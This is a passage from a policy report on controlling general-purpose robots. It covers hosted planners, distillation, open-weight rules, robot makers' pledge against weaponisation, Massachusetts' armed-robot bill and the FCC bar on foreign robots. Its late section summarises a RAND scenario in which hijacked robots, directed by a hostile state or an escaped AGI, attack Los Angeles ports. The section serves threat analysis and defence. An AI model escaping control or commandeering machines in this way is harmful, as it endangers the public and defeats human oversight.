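For any given ability, this control will probably last about a year. That is a rough inference from the estimates for chatbots and home computers, and it could be quite wrong for robots. An owner can run the planning model on a computer in the next room, so it does not have to fit inside the robot. In some designs the planning model gives instructions in plain language, such as "pick up the cup", so a developer can replace that model without retraining the one that moves the arms. An owner whose robot accepts only the maker's software would have to get past that restriction first.

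The host would still control access to its newest abilities, which is useful mainly for preventing harms that need the best model available rather than last year's.

Developers also have commercial reasons to give up this control. Factories and hospitals want robots that work when the network fails, and Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device three months after the original. The company said the new version could learn a task from as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June is another reason to move planning onto the robot. If a hospital's robots had relied on that model, they would have lost their planner on a Friday night even though the hospital had done nothing wrong.

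### Distillation

Developers can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by using its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model on the replies. The new model can learn much of the original's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, without reproducing its weights. If the developer then publishes the new model, people the host would have refused can use those abilities.

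On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation during talks in July as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up so far, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Public evidence does not establish how much of the progress came from distillation.

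Anthropic has responded by making its models harder to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that users can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation in ways that help them extract the model's reasoning. Verifying customers also helps, because it makes it harder to open large numbers of false accounts. But customers still see the answers they pay for, and can use those answers to copy the model.

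Refusing dangerous requests may offer some protection, because a copy can learn only from the answers its developer receives. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks than expected from its general ability. Refusals would protect robot planners less. A customer whose robot uses a hosted planner could record what the cameras saw and what the planner decided, and thousands of hours of ordinary housework would be good training data for a rival model.

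### Whether to restrict open weights

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish an open-weight general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some documentation requirements. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, a little over half the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Newer models may well exceed that threshold.

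Under the European Commission's guidelines, models whose licences include certain commercial restrictions also don't qualify for the exemption, which probably rules out Kimi K3. The guidelines describe general-purpose models mainly as ones that produce language, images or video, so a robot model that produces only movements may fall outside these duties altogether.

US policy mostly leaves published weights alone. In June President Trump signed an order allowing the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework the White House showed companies on 4 August is voluntary and applies to closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*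 (Hess, 2026) both report that the framework leaves out American open-weight models. Xinhua adds that the government might still review these models later if their abilities improve sharply.

The US government also decided against banning Chinese models after debating it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Officials had threatened to put some Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would require US suppliers to get a licence before selling to them. Zhou found that by mid-October officials had not listed any of them over distillation, and that the government was relying on narrower measures such as bans on government purchases.

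Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others warned in July that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models would weaken competition and push users towards Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models whatever the US does, so ending American releases would leave them with Chinese ones. Another objection published in Just Security is that export controls would force developers to run know-your-customer checks on everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access but do little about misuse inside the US. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that a mix of open and closed models spreads defensive tools more widely. For example, the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help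 defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who says developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. Epoch AI provided some evidence of this danger in October, when it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Tech Policy Press has published a middle position that opposes bans but would require open-weight developers to reduce foreseeable risks, just as closed developers should.

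That middle position is stronger than the White House's exemption. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model after release, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model, but with an open-weight model they have to find it before publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that current rules are poorly equipped for models that nobody can recall. A review before release would not require KYC checks on downloads, so it avoids the strongest objection to export controls. But it works only on developers who take part, and most of the leading open-weight models come from China.

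In July, the Chinese government was also considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). If the restrictions covered robot models, they would affect future releases from AgiBot, Unitree and their competitors, but not the copies that people outside China have already downloaded. Other developers could also train replacements, since a model on the scale of GR00T N1 is cheap to train.

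## Robot makers' promise to screen customers and bar weapons

If owners can alter the model that runs a robot, a maker's best chance of keeping the robot from a dangerous person is to refuse the sale. Robotics has no general know-your-customer (KYC) rule, but a voluntary promise comes close. On 6 October 2022, six organisations published an open letter opposing the arming of general-purpose robots. Five of them make robots: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree. The sixth, Open Robotics, developed the robot software ROS.

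*Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* (Contreras, 2022) reports that Boston Dynamics said the companies were responding to videos of people adding weapons to commercial robots. According to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), the signatories held discussions for about a year before publishing the letter.

### What the companies promised

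The signatories made three commitments:

- They would not weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and they would not support others in doing so.
- They would carefully review customers' intended applications, "when possible", to avoid weaponisation.
- They would explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

They also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse, and called on everyone else in robotics to make similar pledges.

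Only the second commitment resembles KYC, and the words "when possible" weaken it a great deal. A company that negotiates each sale can ask what the robot is for, but one that takes orders through an online marketplace may learn only a name and an address. The signatories did not say what a review should involve, set up an outside body to check that reviews take place, or agree on a penalty for a member that stops doing them.

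It is also unclear how the promise applies to armies and police forces. The companies said they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. In *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, Ventresca (2022) took this to mean that the companies accepted armed robots in government hands. On a narrower reading, they accepted the weapons governments already had but still refused to arm their own robots for anyone. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted that the promise did not rule out working with militaries.

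For Open Robotics, the review was close to meaningless. Anyone can download ROS, so there is no sale at which to ask questions.

### Armed robots after the letter

Robots from one signatory, Unitree, soon appeared with weapons. In autumn 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree Go1, according to the defence news site The War Zone. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying a rifle during a joint exercise with Cambodia, and observers identified it as a Unitree model. Unitree has denied selling robots to the Chinese military. The denial may well be true, because an army can buy a commercial robot from a reseller.

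Private companies also began selling armed robots. In April 2024 Throwflame, an Ohio company, started selling a four-legged robot with a flamethrower on its back for $9,420. The robot itself closely resembled Unitree's Go2. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's review, mentions flamethrower robots on sale in the US and robot dogs with machine guns.

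On its product pages, Unitree describes itself as a civilian company and asks customers not to make dangerous modifications, but this request involves no check.

These cases show that the promise did not keep signatories' robots away from weapons, but they are poor evidence of how well screening works. No signatory has published how many customers it has refused, and a buyer who gave up after an awkward question would not appear in any video.

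Members of the US Congress have raised different concerns about Unitree. In May 2025 the leaders of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party asked the Trump administration to investigate the company, citing alleged military links and the risk of surveillance. In December 2025, Reuters reported, a group of lawmakers urged the Pentagon to add Unitree and other firms to its list of companies that allegedly help China's military. Screening American customers would not have resolved either complaint, because both were about Unitree itself.

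### Boston Dynamics and the paintball gun

A maker can also act after the sale. Boston Dynamics' terms for Spot, its four-legged robot, forbid using it to harm or intimidate people or animals, or for anything illegal. A customer who breaks the terms may lose the warranty, and the company can disable the robot remotely, according to Gizmodo Australia.

The art group MSCHF tested the company's promise in February 2021. It had bought a Spot for nearly $75,000, as Input reported, and mounted a paintball gun on its back. Members of the public would take two-minute turns steering the robot around a gallery from their phones and shooting at the art. MSCHF wanted to make the point that police and armies would one day use such robots to kill people.

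Boston Dynamics first tried to persuade MSCHF to give Spot an arm and a paintbrush instead, according to The Daily Dot. Defector reported MSCHF's claim that the company also offered it two free robots if it removed the gun. When persuasion failed, Boston Dynamics publicly condemned the event and, according to Vice's *Boston Dynamics*, objected that it would violate the terms of sale.

The show went ahead. The Conversation reported that it ended with Spot malfunctioning, but this does not establish that Boston Dynamics had switched the robot off.

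The company was unusually well placed to enforce its rules because it knew who the customer was and MSCHF had announced the date and time of the misuse on its own website, which someone planning an attack would not do. A maker can also disable a robot remotely only if the robot can receive its command or needs its regular permission to operate, and neither may be true of a robot that works without a network connection.

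Buyers also have good reasons to dislike remote disabling. A fire service would not want its robot to stop during a rescue because of a billing dispute or a mistaken report. A hacker who broke into the maker's systems might be able to stop every robot at once. In 2025 security researchers reported finding an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1, which added to American fears about Chinese robots. A maker therefore has to convince customers that it would use a remote connection only against misuse, which is hardest for a foreign maker whose government the customer distrusts.

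### Laws that would make the promise binding

Massachusetts has come closest to turning the promise into law. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot with a weapon mounted on it. The act's term "robotic device" covers drones as well as ground robots. A first offender would have to serve at least 18 months and could get up to five years. Using an unarmed robot to threaten a crime, or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone, would carry up to two and a half years for a first offence. Victims could also sue.

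The bill exempts the US Defense Department, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence companies working under a federal contract. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Police would need a warrant to use a robot wherever an officer would need one, and would have to report each use. The state's attorney general could also grant waivers, including for education and entertainment, so a group like MSCHF might be able to apply for one.

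The House vote on 20 May was 155 to 1, according to Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026), a release from the House Speaker. On 23 July the state Senate added a similar ban to a large economic development bill, according to Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). Negotiators from the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a final version, according to MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary (S.3228)* (2026), and the governor could then veto individual sections. In early December 2026 the ban still appeared to be waiting for that agreement.

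Boston Dynamics supports the legislation. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reports that one of the company's lawyers testified for an earlier Senate version in July 2025, alongside the industry groups MassRobotics and AUVSI. A ban would change little for Boston Dynamics, which already refuses to arm its robots, but it would also bind rivals that have made no such promise.

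Other states are further behind. California's legislature passed a bill on armed robots in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September because it would have restricted potentially useful police robots too much, according to Mintz. New York has a proposal. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA has authorised it.

The Massachusetts bill would make the letter's first commitment binding on everyone in the state, but not the second. A shop selling an unarmed robot would not have to ask what the customer wants it for. The ban would therefore work mainly against people who act openly, such as companies selling flamethrower robots and hobbyists posting videos. It would add little deterrence for someone planning a murder, who already faces a much longer sentence. But it would let police act as soon as they found an armed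 robot, without having to prove what its owner intended.

### What it costs to screen a buyer

Screening gets harder to pay for as robots get cheaper. Nobody has published the cost of checking a robot buyer, so the following figures are assumptions:

- A member of staff spends half an hour on every order and another five hours on one order in ten that raises questions. The average is one hour per robot.
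- An hour of staff time costs the company $50, including overheads.
- The company's gross profit is 20% of the price.
- A thorough check, with references and a visit or video call to the place where the robot will work, takes ten hours.

| | $5,000 robot | $75,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $1,000 | $15,000 |
| Basic check ($50) | 5% of profit | 0.3% of profit |
| Thorough check ($500) | 50% of profit | 3.3% of profit |

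A basic customer check is affordable even for a robot priced at about the same level as Unitree's R1. If each robot took an hour to check, only about 29 full-time reviewers could have covered the 38,000 or so humanoids that makers shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. If sales reached ten million robots a year, the industry would need about 5,700 reviewers.

A basic check can establish only who the buyer is, which gives police a name if something goes wrong. A person who wants to arm a robot can say that it is for teaching, so the check can't predict what the buyer will do. The thorough check might catch some of these lies, but few companies would give up half their profit to do it.

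Lost sales may cost as much as the staff who screen customers. If one honest customer in 20 buys from a rival rather than answer questions, the company loses an average of $50 in profit per order, which doubles the cost of the basic check. A rule requiring every seller to screen would remove most of that loss, so a company that takes screening seriously has reason to want one.

### Resellers, second owners and rivals

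A robot maker that sells through other companies may never deal directly with its customers. In April 2021, photographs showed Spot being used in combat training at a French military school. Boston Dynamics told The Verge that a European distributor had supplied the robot and that nobody had told the company about this use beforehand. Spot was expensive and had few distributors, whereas a $5,000 humanoid on AliExpress or Walmart's website is sold through a retailer that carries millions of other products and has no particular knowledge of robots.

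A robot maker could require its resellers to screen customers, and could stop supplying resellers that don't. This is practical with a dozen specialist distributors, but much less so on a marketplace where anyone can buy a robot and list it for resale the next day.

Second-hand sales are even harder to police, because the new owner may never have seen the maker's terms. The maker can ask the first buyer to report a resale, but a private seller has little reason to do so. If the robot needs an online account, as a cloud service or hosted AI model does, the new owner at least has to register.

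Ghost Robotics, which sells four-legged robots to the US military, did not sign the letter, and neither did Tesla, as Ventresca reported. Ghost's chief executive said in 2021 that the company would not dictate to government customers how they used its robots. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker in the first half of 2026, did not exist when the six organisations published their letter in 2022. Of the three companies that led the market in the third quarter, only Unitree was an original signatory.

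### Where a voluntary promise helps

The letter did give other people a pledge to hold the companies to. Journalists who see a rifle on a Unitree robot can ask the company about its pledge, which is harder to dismiss than a general question about ethics. Employees can cite the pledge when a salesperson wants to accept a questionable order. The signatories also asked for legislation, so they could hardly oppose the Massachusetts bill on principle.

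Reputation matters most when the customer is well known. In 2021 the New York Police Department cancelled a $94,000 lease on a Spot after a public outcry, even though the robot was unarmed. But in 2023 the department announced that it was bringing Spot back.

Large orders are also much easier to screen. On the assumptions above, a thousand $5,000 robots would bring in $1 million in gross profit. Investigating the buyer for 200 hours would cost the maker $10,000, or 1% of that profit. The maker would probably be talking to the buyer anyway about delivery dates and training. A buyer it turned away could try to buy the robots in small batches from resellers, but would still have to keep a thousand of them working.

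## The US bar on new foreign-made robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise almost any electronic device before a company can import or sell it in the United States. Its rules therefore apply to every company that wants to sell robots there, while a voluntary promise binds only the companies that sign it. On 28 July 2026 the FCC stopped authorising new models of most foreign-made mobile robots unless the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) approves them.

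US officials wanted to keep foreign governments and hackers out of robots in American homes and factories, and to make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers. They were not trying to stop dangerous people from buying robots.

### How the FCC can close a market

The FCC authorises devices mainly to prevent radio interference. Virtually all products that emit radio-frequency energy, intentionally or not, need this authorisation, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). A humanoid robot's Wi-Fi chip emits this energy intentionally, and its motors and processors emit it as a side effect.

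The FCC also keeps the Covered List, which contains equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk. Equipment on the list cannot receive new authorisation, so new models cannot legally enter the US market. The FCC (2026) explained in a fact sheet that it cannot add equipment on its own initiative and must carry out the decisions of national security agencies. The White House convened officials from those agencies, who sent the FCC their findings on robots on 27 July. The FCC added the robots to the list the next day.

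Robot makers had no transition period. By contrast, the Commerce Department's rule on Chinese and Russian technology in cars takes effect in stages, as the law firm Sidley notes in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

The authorisation requirement gives the US government a chokepoint that the robot market lacks. China has more than 150 humanoid makers, but each needs the FCC's permission to sell a new model in the US. This is a form of licensing that applies to robot models, and buyers need no permission.

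### From named companies to whole categories

The Covered List at first named particular companies. The version the FCC (2026) published with its robot decision begins with five Chinese firms added in March 2021: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and several Chinese telecoms operators followed. Naming companies works poorly for commodity hardware, because another firm can sell much the same product under a different name.

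Since December 2025 the FCC has listed whole categories of foreign-made products, whoever makes them:

| Date | Category | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | Drones cleared for military buyers, drones with enough US content, toy drones and approved products |
| 23 March 2026 | Internet routers | Approved products |
| 28 July 2026 | Power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid | Inverters with enough US content and approved products |
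| 28 July 2026 | Mobile robots | Robots with enough US content and approved products |

Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that the categories are widely understood to be aimed at China, though they apply to every foreign country. A new German or Japanese robot therefore faces the same bar as a Chinese one.

The drone listing has had the most time to take effect. The FCC says more than $4 billion has since gone to US companies that make drones and related products. Military demand would probably have attracted some of that money anyway. The listing's exceptions for military-cleared and mostly American drones were due to end in January 2027, but the FCC has extended them by a year.

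### Which robots the listing covers

The FCC adopted the White House group's definition of an "advanced robotic device", which Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) sets out in full. The robot must:

- be able to move along the ground
- operate at a distance from a human operator, using commands or sensor data
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station
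- have a sensor that perceives its surroundings
- be able to connect to a network at 200 kilobits per second or more
- use software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation.

The software can run on the robot or on a remote server, and the definition explicitly includes the weights of AI models. But the software's origin does not affect whether the robot counts as foreign.

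The definition leaves out cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots. A factory arm that is exempt when bolted to the floor could be covered if it were mounted on a wheeled base. The FCC has confirmed that the listing includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers that fit the definition, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). On 20 August the FCC added that guided vehicles that carry goods around warehouses and factories may also qualify, even if they follow fixed paths, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

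The definition excludes robots that cannot connect to a network. That is reasonable for a rule about foreign access, since nobody can take over such a robot from abroad.

### The security flaws behind the decision

The White House group argued that attackers could steal a networked robot's data or take control of its movements. K&L Gates describes three incidents that the group cited:

- In early 2026, someone discovered a flaw that exposed thousands of household robots to outsiders, including their live video, microphones and maps of people's homes.
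- In September 2025, researchers publicised a way to take over Unitree robots. An attacker could use one robot to look for others nearby, which raised the possibility of an attack spreading by itself.
- In April 2025, a report described a possible backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs that gave outsiders full control.

These incidents are good evidence that robots on the market have had serious security flaws, but weaker evidence for a rule based on where a robot comes from, because an American company can write insecure software too. A robot that meets the US-content test needs no special security review, and a foreign robot with a known flaw can stay on sale if the FCC authorised the model before 28 July.

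The group also worried about supply. If American factories, warehouses and police forces came to rely on foreign robots, a foreign government could disrupt them by stopping deliveries or spare parts, even if the robots were perfectly secure.

### A test based on the cost of parts

A robot is exempt from the listing if it is a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules for government purchases. To qualify, it must be manufactured in the United States, and US-made components must account for more than 65% of its total component cost. Sidley and Crowell & Moring, citing the regulation, say the threshold rises to 75% in 2029. K&L Gates gives 70%, citing the FCC's guidance.

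For a robot with $20,000 of parts, 65% is $13,000 and 75% is $15,000. If an American company assembles the robot in the US, the results are:

| US-made parts | Share of cost | Through 2028 | From 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,600 | 63% | Covered | Covered |
| $13,200 | 66% | Not covered | Covered |
| $15,200 | 76% | Not covered | Not covered |

The first two robots could be almost identical, with only $600 of parts coming from different countries. If the company assembled any of these robots in Mexico, the listing would cover it whatever the parts cost.

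Because the test uses cost, a maker can raise a robot's US share by paying more for American parts. If the maker of the first robot replaces a $500 Chinese motor with a $1,000 American one, US-made parts account for $13,600 of the $20,500 total, or just over 66%, and the robot qualifies. The remaining third can still include a Chinese camera or network module, although these matter far more to security than an expensive metal frame.

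The test also does not depend on who designed the robot. A humanoid designed and programmed by a Chinese company could qualify if it were built in the US from mostly American parts. The test generally covers only components that go directly into the robot, so a motor made in the US can count as American even if its magnets come from China. A maker could therefore pass the test and still have to stop production if China withheld the magnets.

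Parts from allied countries don't count as domestic. A company that replaces Chinese gears with Japanese ones may have a more secure supply, but it comes no closer to the 65% threshold. Most humanoid makers will find that threshold hard to reach, since Morgan Stanley estimated that just avoiding Chinese suppliers would nearly triple the cost of parts.

### Approval from the Department of War

A maker that fails the content test can apply for a "Conditional Approval", which exempts particular models. Only the Department of War can grant one for robots, while either it or the Department of Homeland Security can grant one for drones, routers and inverters.

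The application is partly a security review and partly an investment plan. According to Sidley, a robot maker must disclose its owners, its suppliers and the countries where it developed the design and software. It must also say how many people it will hire in the US, how much factory space it will add and how much it will spend. A senior officer has to certify the application, and the company then reports on its progress every quarter. The department's decisions are final, and it can end the approval of a company that breaks its commitments and permanently bar that company from reapplying.

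Robot makers must apply by 1 January 2028. After that, a company cannot seek individual approval for a new foreign-made model unless the government changes the deadline.

On 20 November 2026 the FCC announced that 71 companies had received exemptions, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). In return, the companies had promised to invest $4.4 billion and create 4,700 jobs, or about $62 million and 66 jobs each on average. These figures cover drones, routers, robots and inverters, so robot makers may account for only a small part of them.

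Some approvals are short-term. Converge Digest's *FCC Exempts Nokia Wi-Fi 8 Router, Elevon UAS* describes one for a Nokia router that lasts until October 2027 and another for three Elevon drones until the end of 2026. The guidance for robots does not state a fixed term.

### What companies can still sell

The listing applies only to new models. If the FCC authorised a foreign robot model before 28 July, its maker can keep producing it, shops can keep importing and selling it, and existing owners can keep using it. A model that had no authorisation by that date is not exempt, even if it had already been designed or was in a warehouse.

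Companies can also sell robot parts separately. The drone listing includes eight categories of critical components, but the robot listing includes none, so it does not cover a motor or battery sold on its own. Hobbyists can therefore still buy foreign parts for a published design such as Berkeley Humanoid Lite.

The listing does not affect federal agencies' purchases, though other rules can restrict them. The House of Representatives' defence bill has a section aimed at humanoids from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

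The protection for older models may not last. In July the FCC proposed ending imports and sales of some "military-grade" drones it had already approved, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains. The proposal includes drone docking stations and drones weighing 55 pounds or more, but would let people keep flying drones they own, according to Commercial UAV News' *FCC Extends Drone Exemptions, Proposes Military-Grade Ban*. The FCC could propose something similar for robots.

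### Why older robots needed permission for updates

The listing could have made robots already in American homes less secure. Makers normally modify an authorised device through a "permissive change", which avoids a new application. In October 2025 the FCC voted to exclude equipment on the Covered List from this procedure. When it later listed foreign robots, the exclusion also applied to models it had already authorised. A maker could have kept selling a robot with a security flaw but could not have legally changed its software to fix the flaw.

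The FCC had already run into this problem with drones. It listed them on 22 December 2025 but did not waive the restriction on updates until 21 January. For robots, it issued the waiver the same day it listed them. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates "that mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include updates that fix security flaws or keep a robot working with new operating systems.

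The waiver is less clear about updates that give a robot new skills. The FCC allows all updates that ensure "continued functionality", but teaching a humanoid to open doors adds a function. Robots now depend so much on AI models that an older robot could stop being useful if it can't get updates that add skills.

The waiver is also an awkward compromise. Officials feared that foreign companies could take control of robots through their network connections, but owners need those companies to send software updates over the same connections. Cutting the companies off would leave the robots vulnerable to anyone else who discovered a flaw. A rule that applied before the robots reached people's homes would have avoided this choice.

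### Intel's factory vehicles

The general waiver does not cover hardware changes, so a company must ask for permission separately. Intel did so in October because it uses foreign-made guided vehicles in its US chip factories. It feared that the vehicles would not receive equipment updates, which could hinder chip production (Hess, 2026, *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*).

The FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver on 22 October. Collins (2026) reported in *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* that the FCC wanted to avoid disrupting the supply of US chipmaking services to Intel's customers. The waiver lets Intel keep using and servicing specified automated guided vehicles and make certain changes to them, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026). Wiley says it was the first permission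 to modify the hardware of an already authorised robot.

The measure was intended to secure American supply chains, but it put Intel, one of the country's most important chipmakers, at risk. The exemption process solved the problem within three months of the listing, but Intel is large and has an obvious claim to strategic importance. A small warehouse that needs to replace a discontinued sensor might find it harder to get the FCC's attention.

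### Chips from companies on the list

A separate rule that took effect on 13 October 2026 lets the FCC refuse authorisation to a device because of a "logic-bearing" component, such as a processor, even if an American company assembled the device in the US. The rule applies if the component was made by a company named on the Covered List that would itself be barred from getting authorisation for the finished product.

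The FCC had used the rule against two products by late October, according to Wiley. Both contained components from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The FCC did not name the products, but TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* says such chips are typically used in home security cameras and dashcams.

Device makers may struggle to follow the rule because the FCC does not publish a complete list of the companies whose components can trigger it (its list of subsidiaries, for example, is not exhaustive). A robot maker may have to trace who owns the supplier of each processor, including processors inside ready-made camera or radio modules.

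The component rule does not close the gap in the domestic-content test, because it applies only to companies named on the Covered List, and the July version named no humanoid maker. An American company could therefore put a Unitree controller in its own robot if enough of the other parts were American.

### Prices, research and Unitree's sales

The bar should have little effect on US robot prices at first, because shops can still import existing models. The effect will probably grow as those models age. Unitree has cut the price of its R1 partly by introducing a simpler version, but a similar version would now need its own authorisation. Makers also cannot easily redesign an older model to use cheaper parts, because most hardware changes need a waiver. American buyers may end up paying more than buyers elsewhere, or using older robots.

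Unitree has warned that the restrictions could hurt its future US sales. Losing those sales would be costly because the company relies heavily on foreign customers. But the US has less influence over humanoid makers as a whole, because China is a much larger market for most of them than the US.

The bar affects American researchers more slowly. Many laboratories use Chinese robots because they are cheap and easy to reprogram, and they can still buy authorised models. FCC rules also allow limited imports of unauthorised devices for research and development. Wiley reports that the current limit is 4,000 units, but the FCC has proposed cutting it to 40 for equipment on the Covered List. Forty robots would be plenty for most university groups, but too few for a company that wanted hundreds of new foreign robots to collect training data for an AI model.

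### Supporters and critics

FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in September that the Covered List process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*). The best case for listing robots, made in Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, is that the US has acted before foreign robots become as deeply embedded as foreign telecoms equipment did. A bar on new models is much easier to enforce than an order to remove millions of machines that people already depend on. The article also welcomes a protected market in which American companies can learn to build affordable robots.

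Protection could have the opposite effect if American makers face too little competition to lower their prices. They also need parts, and the cheapest ones mostly come from China. The content test would push makers to find American suppliers, but parts bought from Japan or Europe in the meantime wouldn't count toward it.

Another objection concerns who should make these decisions. The lawyer Peter Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's actions raise serious questions about the future of the Commerce Department office that handles technology linked to foreign adversaries. That office's car rule targets connections to China and Russia, so it doesn't restrict companies from allied countries. The FCC's approach is broader, but companies can't avoid it as easily by moving final assembly to a third country.

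Enforcement against sellers is at an early stage. sUAS News' *‘Shell game’ exposed* (2026) reports that in July the FCC proposed fines of $25,000 each for ten technology companies that had not answered its questions during investigations into sales of banned drones and surveillance equipment. Because the fines are for not answering, they do not establish that the companies sold banned products. A $25,000 fine may also do little to deter a seller that can change its name and disappear.

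The bar partly addresses foreign access and supply dependence, and it should become more effective as older robots wear out. It does much less to prevent misuse. Anyone can buy an authorised Unitree robot without explaining what it is for, and an owner can alter its software without help from China. The Covered List would not prevent an American company from selling a stronger humanoid with no built-in controls. The bar might make robots scarcer by raising their price, but a person who needs only one could still buy an older model.

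## Proposals for overseeing robots already in many hands

The FCC's bar affects which new robots Americans can buy, but not how they use the ones they own. Other proposals cover how makers secure and update robots already in use, how police identify them, who can stop them and who pays when they injure someone. The EU and China are introducing rules of this kind, though most of the EU's apply only to machines sold after a certain date.

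### RAND's scenario of a mass takeover

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks do not stop an attacker who takes over other people's robots instead of buying them. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US think tank RAND, examines this threat in an imagined future with millions of robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, and with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In this scenario, an attacker exploits a flaw that many of the machines share, or corrupts a software update, and sends them instructions. The machines work out how to carry them out on their own. The attacker could be a hostile government or an AGI system that has escaped human control.

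In the paper's most detailed example, hijacked machines carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads that emergency services need. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle about a third of US container shipping.

Vermeer and colleagues did not estimate how likely this attack is, and parts of it look improbable in 2026. Humanoids are still few and can do little practical work, so cars and drones would cause most of the damage. The attacker would also need a large supply of explosives, which governments already control. But one flaw could realistically affect many robots, as researchers have already found with Unitree's robots.

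The paper also covers smaller crimes, such as using a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone. These would require only one robot and no AGI, and the attacker would be less likely to be injured or identified.

### Safe design, security and law

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid with three layers. The base is safe design. A robot that malfunctions should go somewhere it can wait safely, such as a corner of the room, and a person should monitor the crucial steps of any hazardous job. The middle layer is security against hackers and physical tampering. The top layer is law, including liability for makers and sellers, safety standards, limits on use, and bans on the riskiest combinations of abilities. They worry most about a robot that moves easily, has dexterous hands and carries a computer powerful enough to run AGI.

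Another proposal borrows a principle from cybersecurity called least functionality. A maker would give a robot only the sensors, strength and computing power its job requires, and would have to justify anything more. A hacker can do far less with a robot vacuum cleaner than with a humanoid. The principle conflicts with the main commercial reason for building humanoids, which is that one machine can do many jobs.

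The restrictions would depend on the place as well as the robot. A cleaning robot could work in most offices with few rules, but not in a military command centre or the Oval Office, where the risk of spying outweighs the labour it saves.

### Nine example rules

The paper gives nine examples of possible rules. It does not rate how easily owners could undo them or whether they would work on robots already in use, so the last two columns are inferences from how robots work.

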